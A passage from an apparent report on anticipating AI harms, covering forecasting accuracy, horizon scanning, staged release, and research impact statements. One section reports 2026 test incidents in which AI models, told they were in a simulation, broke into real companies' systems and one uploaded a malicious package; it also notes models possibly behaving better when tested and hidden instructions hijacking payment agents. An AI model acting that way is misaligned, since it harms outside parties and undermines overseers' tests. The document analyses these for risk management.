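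AI seems to have caught up with the best human forecasters very quickly on this kind of test. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on one leaderboard, where lower scores are better, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the leaderboard, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level.

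In the ransomware study, each expert had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which makes up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. With nine experts, that is as many as 900 estimates for one scenario, and the work takes weeks or months. No company could repeat this for every new model. Forecasting bots, programs that use AI models to make predictions, could update the estimates every week with much less work, and people could concentrate on the questions where the bots disagree or change their answers sharply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated probabilities, it stayed within 6% of the human experts on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were sometimes 70% lower, and nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

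The bots have forecast well on questions that people could settle within months, often with plenty of published information to draw on, including other people's forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the questions on the same leaderboard that came from prediction markets, where forecasters could see the market's price. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters reliably did better than that price, and an imagined AI catastrophe has no such price to start from.

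Scoring is also a poor test of forecasts of rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the tenfold mistake worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was about 250 times as large. Other scoring rules penalize such mistakes more heavily, but distinguishing a good forecaster from a lucky one still takes a great many questions. For catastrophes, it is more useful to have bots forecast the earlier steps, such as whether, before June, a bank will report a theft by a hijacked agent. Analysts can then use the outcomes to correct the risk model while there is still time to act.

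### When a range or a ranking is more honest

Risk management standards allow people to express a risk in words, in broad bands or as a number, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. The choice should depend on what the estimator knows. Some harms from the personal agent show the differences:

| Harm | What the company has to go on | Honest form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays twice after a page times out | Records of millions of payments | A figure with a margin of error |
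| A hidden instruction sends money to a thief | A known path and a few incidents | A range, with the assumptions behind each end |
| Agent makers charge shops for favourable treatment | A believable mechanism but no data | A place in a ranking, or a broad band |
| Something nobody has described | Nothing | No number, and a statement that the list is incomplete |

One method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe sorts likelihood and severity into bands. Each band might cover a tenfold range, such as from once in 100 years to once in 1,000. Bands this wide avoid implying that anyone can tell a 2% risk from a 3% one. A ranking is even less precise. A team can use it to decide what to work on first, but not to tell whether the top item is dangerous enough to delay a release, or whether it is twice or 200 times as bad as the second.

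When an estimate is a range, someone still has to decide which end to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that a cautious regulator could use the upper end, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary rules could use the lower. An assessor who publishes only one end, or only the middle, makes that decision about how to treat uncertainty for everyone else. For large losses, the chance of exceeding a stated amount is often more useful than an average, since a government may be able to absorb $1 billion every year but not $50 billion at once.

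Sometimes nobody needs a precise estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the damage from the $50 billion event. It pays for itself if the event happens more often than

$20 million / $25 billion = 0.0008 times a year

or about once in 1,250 years. Experts who can't agree whether the event would happen once in 50 years or once in 500 can still agree that the safeguard is worth buying.

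## How well foresight has done, and why it misses

How much to trust estimates like these depends partly on how earlier attempts to look ahead turned out. A fair check counts hits, where searchers warned of something that came to matter; false alarms, where what they warned of never did; and misses, where something they had not named came to matter. Most reviews leave out the misses. Finding them takes separate research, since a published list shows only what its writers thought of.

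### Scans old enough to check

The annual conservation scans began because conservationists had failed to anticipate the environmental harm from biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental effects, and that the harm became apparent only much later. It seemed that conservationists might have foreseen it if they had been looking.

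The first scan, in 2009, produced 15 topics. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on each topic, counted how often scientific journals and the news had mentioned it before and after the scan, and held a Delphi-style vote on how much its importance had changed. Five topics had had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a small effect, and three had not emerged. If a moderate effect counts as a hit, the scan got 11 out of 15. The topics weren't safe guesses either, since 77% of respondents to the researchers' 2010 survey of conservation organisations had not heard of microplastics.

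This is a good result, but the people who ran the scan assessed it themselves. Some of the later articles may exist because the scan was widely read and influenced what scientists studied. The review did not compare the scan with anything else, such as a list compiled in an afternoon from science magazines. It also did not count misses, so nobody knows whether the scan caught most of the decade's important new issues or only a few. The organisers say they have struggled to recruit people who understand a wide range of new technologies, which may have left gaps. They now rank topics by median score instead of the mean, which stops one enthusiast from pushing a topic up the list but gives even less weight to a small group that knows something the others don't.

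*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated predictions by Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as one would evaluate a medical test. It compared the centre's predictions of which new health technologies would have a significant impact with experts' judgments, three to five years later, of which ones had, and counted the misses.

- The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that went on to have an impact.
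- It had correctly passed over 73% of those that did not.
- Of the technologies it flagged, 14% had an impact.
- Of those it passed over, 98% had none.

These figures are consistent if about 6 in every 100 technologies turned out to matter. The centre would then have flagged about 4 of those 6, along with 25 of the other 94, or roughly seven alerts for every useful one. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who dismissed every new technology would have been right 94% of the time. The 71% is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 36% to 92%) because so few technologies mattered. Whether seven alerts per hit is acceptable depends on what follows an alert, since delaying a useful treatment does more harm than writing an unnecessary two-page briefing.

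A Spanish programme that looks for new devices, tests and procedures identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of its main sources, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, found that 31% of the technologies later received a full assessment, and that the programme had identified all of these three years beforehand. The other 69% are not all false alarms, because a technology identified in 2022 had little time to be assessed. An assessment also doesn't prove that a technology is important, since the scan may have helped to get it assessed.

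### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about standard AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

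When an event given a 10% chance happens, that alone is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But general improvements in language models would have raised all four results together, so the misses look more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

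People overestimate progress in some technologies. The same forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Neither the individual forecasters nor their combined forecast beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Their accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was, so a good record on three-year questions is not yet a reason to prefer someone's estimate of the risk of human extinction.

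A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 had better results. Many worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| | Starting value given | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
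| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it seems, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24% around the time of the survey. Still, the group predicted most of the test scores well. Its forecasts of revenue and public opinion were worse. The survey had given respondents an old revenue figure for OpenAI, but that explains only part of the error, since revenue grew almost fivefold in a year and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

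For anyone worried about harm, the hacking forecast is the most important error in the table. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish a high score that might bring scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would admit as well as what AI could do. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Nobody can score their forecast about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework in April 2025.

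Forecasts for 2026 have gone out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had managed between them. Results from such small tests should be read with caution, but the forecast was still five years out.

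In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel predicted that the longest METR time horizon, at the stricter standard of 80% success, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open. The experts did not expect eight-hour tasks until about 2030. If this measure grew as fast as METR's main one did in 2026, it would have passed eight hours by about October. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code.

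The rules of a question can also delay its answer for years. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving these famous mathematical problems. The question requires the institute to recognize the solution, which it can do no sooner than two years after publication, as a forecaster explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A proof published in 2029 would come too late to count, even if mathematicians accepted it at once. Some panel members may have lowered their estimates because of that rule, so the 20% doesn't show clearly what they expected of AI.

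### Two opposite mistakes about biology

The forecasts closest to a search for harms concern whether AI could help someone start an epidemic. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done so by April 2025.

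The same institute then collected forecasts for a randomised trial of what beginners could do in a real laboratory. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had the internet, and half had the internet and several AI models from summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with the predictions of 77 superforecasters and specialists:

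| Novices who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Virologists' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 8% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 40% | 16% | 5.2% |

Given the group sizes, about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but not one as large as the forecasters expected. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

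So forecasters thought expert-level answers were years away when they were months away, and they greatly overestimated how much such answers would help beginners. A risk model needs both estimates, and two errors in opposite directions can produce a reasonable total by accident. Neither superforecasters nor experts were reliably better. Superforecasters predicted AI test results less accurately than experts in the 2022 tournament but predicted the laboratory trial's results more accurately than virologists, though the groups in the trial were small enough that chance may explain some of the difference.

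### Predicted harms and what followed

Tests and trials at least produce a number, but it is much harder to judge whether a warning about society came true. Three well-known warnings about AI show why.

Before the 2024 elections, some writers predicted that AI-generated content would wreck democratic institutions. Fakes did appear, including a recorded call in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the state's primary. Democratic institutions survived the year. This means that people who predicted convincing fakes were right and only those who predicted the end of democracy were wrong, though many predictions fell somewhere in between. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) described how synthetic media might mislead voters, but it would be unfair to count their scenario as a false alarm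 because they explicitly made no claim about how likely it was.

The warnings about filter bubbles had a similar problem. Cass Sunstein in 2001 and Eli Pariser in 2011 worried that personalised media would limit people to opinions they already held. Lazar notes that events were much more complicated, but it is hard to judge how wrong the warnings were, because nobody had said how closed the bubbles would be, how many people they would contain or by when. A claim that could be scored would be more like "by 2020, most users of this site will go a month without seeing a news story from a source they disagree with".

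Discrimination by machine-learning systems is the hardest of the three to judge. Lazar credits early warnings with keeping the damage down. If so, the predictions turned out false because people acted on them. But the danger may also never have been very large, or may have yet to arrive. Harm to elections may also be still to come, since a quiet 2024 is little evidence of what the much better models of 2026 could do.

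Health scanning shows how much this can distort a score. Simpson and colleagues point out that the main purpose of an early warning system is to help control how a technology spreads, so it may reduce the impact it predicts. Suppose the British centre issued 30 alerts and 4 of the technologies had a large impact, while 5 more would have had one if managers had not read the alert and acted. The centre would score 4 out of 30, or about 13%, in the review, although 9 of its alerts had been useful. A warning can also help bring about what it describes, as when a published scan draws researchers to a topic.

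The best evidence would come from places where people ignored the warning. If Lazar is right, hiring systems at companies that never tested for bias should discriminate more than those at similar companies that did. If both groups show similarly little discrimination, something other than the warnings probably explains the low level of harm. Companies rarely publish the data for such a comparison. A team can make its warnings easier to judge by writing down in advance what it expects to happen if nobody acts, and recording who acted and what they changed.

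### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 are easier to examine, because the companies reported what happened. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real external systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

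Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed the same about one of its models, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

People had foreseen much of this in general terms. Developers were testing for hacking ability because they thought it dangerous, and Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that a model could do serious damage before its release. They also worried that a model might recognise a test and behave better than it would outside one. In the Anthropic cases the problem was closer to the reverse, because the models had been instructed to attack and falsely told that nothing around them was real.

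The testers missed that this statement was false. A sealed test network and an accurate description of it protect outsiders, but here a single mistake left the network unsealed and the description false. A team using STPA, a method in which analysts ask when each instruction would be unsafe, might have found this. The instruction "Break into this machine" is unsafe whenever the machine belongs to someone else, so the team would have asked what could cause that, how anyone would notice, and whether the model should stop when it sees signs of a real company. This is easy to say in hindsight, but before the incidents it would have been one of many possible faults in a long document about test equipment.

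Whether foresight succeeded here depends on how specifically one describes the harm, as it does when a court decides what was foreseeable. People had listed "a model causes damage during testing" as a possible harm. That description could justify a safety budget, but an engineer could not have known from it which setting to check.

### Why searches miss

Some misses happen because nobody knows what a system can already do. Tests can't rule an ability out, and Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from material a user gives it. They also note that evaluators only test for abilities they have thought of. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological dangers that no human specialist would. More testing reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, so a search that relies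 on test results needs a safety margin for abilities the testers missed.

People can also find unexpected uses for a familiar technology. Mobile phones were ordinary in 2009, yet 31% of respondents in the conservation survey had not heard of using them to collect environmental data. That use was helpful, but harmful ones appear in the same way. Searchers will miss them if they watch only for new inventions, or if only new models trigger a search. Complaints and reports from users are more likely to reveal a new use of an old system.

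Interactions are difficult to foresee because each specialist sees only one part. In the 2026 incidents, the model could hack, the network had a fault, and public software repositories accept uploads from strangers. A person responsible for any one of these might reasonably have thought it safe enough. The oyster virus at the British farm is a similar case. The farm had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France, and someone who studied only the disease could easily have overlooked the trade in second-hand equipment.

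Predictions of harm can also be too high or too low because people change what they do. Bernardi and colleagues mention pedestrian accidents and smoking in Britain, both of which rose and later fell as the country adjusted. A forecast that extended the early trend in road deaths would have been far too high. But people also adjust in ways that increase exposure. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue in 2025 means that customers took up the technology faster than even enthusiasts expected, so a fault in a widely used model reaches more of them.

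The last cause is that sometimes a search finds the danger and nobody acts on it. The British government, for example, rehearsed a pandemic in 2016 and left many of the lessons unused. The warning may be too vague, arrive after the budget is settled, or go to someone who can't change anything. Better scanning won't help with these problems. If a company's reports described most of its accidents before they happened, it should fund follow-up on findings before it pays for another workshop.

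### Limiting the damage when a search misses

Since every search will miss something, developers and governments also need ways to keep an unforeseen harm small. In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small group first and widens access gradually. This works well for harms that are common and show up quickly, such as an agent that often books the wrong date. It works badly for rare ones. Suppose a fault seriously hurts one user in 100,000 each month. If a company tries the system on 10,000 people for a month, the chance of seeing even one case is

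1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

The company will probably see nothing and go ahead. With 100 million users, the fault would then hurt about 1,000 people a month. A small trial also reveals little about how shops, banks and criminals will respond, because they have no reason to change their behaviour until many people use the product. A stage can also fail completely if the system spreads beyond it. Meta first gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and somebody leaked it online a week later. Staged release would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened before release. But testers could also work in stages, starting with harmless tasks and checking that the network is closed before they let a model attack anything.

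Monitoring after release covers the much larger group that a trial leaves out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of payments to a new account, and cut off customers who break its rules, but it can't watch copies that run on other people's computers. It may also misread its own data. If veterans stop going to counsellors because they prefer an app, the company's records will show loyal users and long conversations, which look like success. To notice the harm, someone would also have to track appointments at the clinics. This means choosing what to measure outside the product before the launch, because nobody can tell whether attendance has fallen without earlier figures.

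Detecting a harm helps only if someone can still stop it, which is why Collingridge preferred decisions that were easy to undo. For the veterans' app, this could mean keeping the counsellors employed during a two-year trial and setting a date by which the department must decide whether to continue. Once the counsellors have left and the clinics have closed, switching off the app would leave veterans without a replacement. A company can make its decisions easier to reverse by keeping the previous model available and giving new permissions an expiry date, but it can't recall leaked private messages or weights it has published. Bernardi and colleagues add that people with access to a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, so a later correction to the official version won't reach everyone.

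These three measures depend on the cooperation of whoever controls the model, and over time more people will control such models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for about a tenth as much. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Restrictions can also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses is less help to students and doctors.

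Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. They divide the possible measures according to where they interrupt the path to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. Against a gang that hijacks personal agents to steal money, the three could look like this:

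- **Avoidance:** banks make it harder for criminals to open accounts under false names, and police make arrest more likely.
- **Defence:** a bank holds any large payment to a new recipient for a day and asks the customer about it.
- **Remedy:** the bank refunds the victim quickly, and a small shop that shipped goods to the thief can claim on insurance.

The payment delay would also stop many frauds that don't involve AI, and the refund would help however the theft happened. This breadth is the main advantage of adaptation against unforeseen harms. Spare equipment, backups and compensation funds can be useful even if nobody predicted the exact accident.

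Some evidence suggests that specialists expect adaptation to work. In the institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen both customers and orders. The screening is adaptation because it would work whichever model a customer had used. But these are opinions from a panel that misjudged when the capability would arrive, and the study did not test either measure. Bernardi and colleagues likewise offer their examples to prompt ideas, without judging how well each would work.

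Adaptation can't undo deaths, and it often protects large organisations before small ones, since a bank can afford a fraud team and a corner shop can't. It also takes time. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but only after many people had been killed. A new kind of fraud can spread within weeks, so a bank that waits for the fraud to appear before building the payment delay will be too late to protect the first victims.

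## What happened when researchers were required to state possible harms

Most of the searches described so far were voluntary, but a standing obligation also has to work on people who are reluctant to search. A leading AI conference, a Stanford grant programme and a British research funder have each required researchers to write down how their work might cause harm. There is plenty of evidence about what researchers wrote in response, a little about whether they changed their projects, and almost none about whether the requirements prevented harm.

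### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began requiring every paper to include a "broader impact" section on the work's good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them. Reviewers checked whether papers addressed the subject adequately, but the organisers did not reject papers for a poor statement alone.

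Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers that the conference published that year. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The organisers had provided a 191-word example, which may have suggested to authors how much to write. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

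About 10% of papers effectively opted out, and the rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

This pattern is mostly reasonable, since it is hard to say who might suffer from a new proof. More surprisingly, three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement although their authors were allowed to skip it. The computer vision statements are more worrying, because they averaged only 166 words even though the field includes face recognition. Statements in language papers averaged 223 words, even excluding the GPT-3 paper.

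Authors also used more positive language than negative. On average, a statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, and words like "strength" appeared about twice as often as words like "limitation". Counting words is crude, because an author who promises to reduce harm uses a negative word to describe a benefit. But the result fits the authors' incentives, since they were describing the dangers of their work to the people who would decide whether to publish it.

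Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely and, according to Ashurst and colleagues, sorted them by the kinds of impact they mentioned, such as privacy, jobs and the environment, by how specific and certain the authors were, and by what they recommended. This sorting helps find subjects that researchers neglect, but it can't show whether they identified the right dangers for their own papers. Both studies also drew on a narrow range of authors. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one in Africa.

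The organisers sent 13 papers to a group of ethics advisers because a reviewer had flagged ethical concerns, though the papers had strong technical reviews. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. The organisers, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), attribute the four rejections to ethical considerations. Removing a dataset changes the research itself, which revising the impact section may not do. The advisers brought about both kinds of change, but they were sent only 13 of the more than 9,400 submissions.

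### From a compulsory section to a checklist

The organisers dropped the separate section after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these matters. The checklist that replaced the section asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, alongside questions about code, data and limitations. They could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. The 2020 section had not counted towards the page limit, but from 2021 any such discussion did, so it took space from the technical results. The organisers also raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

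The change serves as a rough test of what happens when an obligation is relaxed. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found that only 768 of the papers from 2021 (32.9%) discussed social impact, compared with about 90% the year before. The researchers used software that searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so it may have missed some discussions. They read a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found no discussion in any of them. Because that sample was so small, up to about 22% of the passed-over papers could still have contained one, but even then the total for 2021 would be less than half. Many researchers who wrote something in 2020 probably did so only because they had to.

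Authors who still wrote about harm in 2021 rarely tried to reduce it. In a random sample of 231 statements, 11% included a proposal for reducing a harm, and five papers (2.2%) carried one out. More than a third of the statements discussed benefits, although the instructions were now about negative effects. Many authors blamed the danger on malicious users, biased data or use in the wrong setting. Liu and colleagues thought this suggested that authors felt they had little control, or were declining responsibility. Authors sometimes did have little control. Someone who publishes a general method for cleaning up blurred images can't choose who uses it, though they could still test how it performs on faces with different skin tones.

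In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells authors to consider possible negative effects, but doesn't require a separate section on them. The checklist now appears with every accepted paper, whereas attaching it was optional in 2021. The conference's code of ethics lists areas of concern, including surveillance and the environment, and bars research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. The ethics reviewers can't reject it, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

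ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, would also begin publishing authors' completed checklists with accepted papers. This at least lets readers check a hasty "yes" against the paper.

### Which papers reached an ethics reviewer

Ethics review at NeurIPS depends on technical reviewers to flag problems, and they do so inconsistently. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. As part of a wider experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have given an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more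 than chance would predict. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another about roughly 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews, judging from the published percentages. Both reviewers saw a problem in about 39% of these papers, and neither did in 35%. Late in the process, the organisers searched all submissions for certain keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged, and others that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

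The conference rejected one paper from its main programme on ethical grounds and accepted eight on conditions, all of which the authors met. Bengio and colleagues describe the purpose of the ethics review as educational, so a low number of rejections does not by itself mean that it failed. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews, and some authors said the comments had led to significant improvements.

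False alarms were still common the following year. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main programme, at least 103 of which had no apparent ethical problem. Reviewers had flagged more than 112 without giving a reason. Requiring them to explain each flag in a sentence would probably have saved the ethics reviewers a good deal of work.

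### Stanford's review before funding

American universities already have institutional review boards, committees that protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A researcher building a surveillance system from public photographs might therefore not need their approval.

In 2020 Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, working with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants for AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process and its first year:

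1. Applicants attach a short statement to the grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits and sends only those to the ethics panel.
3. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal and write comments, which go to the applicants without the panel members' names.
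4. The panel either clears the proposal or asks for a reply, and the exchange can go through several rounds.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money. The institute keeps the final decision.

In early versions, applicants named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began asking what applicants would do about each danger, a question that is harder to answer with reassurance.

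The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every proposal.

One large project planned an AI tutor for schools. The panel asked whose data would train it, whether schools might use it to replace teachers, and whether it would neglect the pupils most likely to drop out. A system rewarded for keeping pupils enrolled may learn to focus on those who are easiest to keep. The team promised to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room and to test it with varied groups of pupils.

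Other promises were weaker. A team developing a way to sense stress at work recognised that oppressive employers could use it to watch their staff. After two rounds of comments, the researchers agreed that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features of their design and why they mattered. This might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

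The strongest evidence for outside review is that panel members raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 of the 25 that they cleared straight away. Applicants most often wrote about whether their data represented everyone, while panel members most often raised harm to particular groups, such as poorer people who could not use the technology. These findings come from comparing what applicants and panel members wrote, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the process, but they don't show that the additional risks were serious.

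### What the Stanford researchers reported

After the first round, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, rising to 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals passed at the first attempt would do so only if they had to.

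The 58% is uncertain even as a measure of opinion. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share would fall to about 38%. The researchers had also just received money from a programme that required the review, and a few said they had applied partly because of the review. The study had no earlier survey and no group of similar, unreviewed projects for comparison.

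Interviews with 16 grant holders suggested a more modest effect. Four could name something specific they had changed. One engineering team was considering whether to make privacy its main research question instead of one feature of a project on buildings. Six expected the review to affect work that was still at an early stage. Five saw no effect on their design, and another could not act on the panel's comments because the data had already been collected.

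Most survey respondents (73%) thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. Fear of embarrassment seems to be a useful motive, but it works best for harms that a colleague would find obvious. Several researchers wanted more help, and one in medicine said the panel should "tell us how big the issues really are". The process produced a list of harms and remedies but did not estimate how likely each harm was or how much damage it would do, so the researchers had to judge which ones mattered.

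Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In the first year, only 10 of 35 applicants had mentioned misuse. Generative AI may explain part of the increase. But applicants now also fill in a template that suggests common risks, and the later figures may include risks the panel raised. The submission includes no new figures on how many projects changed.

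It does describe a case in which the review led to further work. A team planned software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised from the examples in the template that someone could use it to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel thought this was not enough. After consulting federal officials, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel's staff then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI still asks for a one-page statement in its *2026 Seed Grants* call and includes the panel's recommendation among its selection criteria.

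### The British risk registers

About a decade before the NeurIPS experiment, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council tried something similar with nanoscience, the study and manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Grant applicants had to submit a risk register listing the dangers they foresaw. The council explicitly asked them to include effects on the environment, health and society, as well as ethical concerns.

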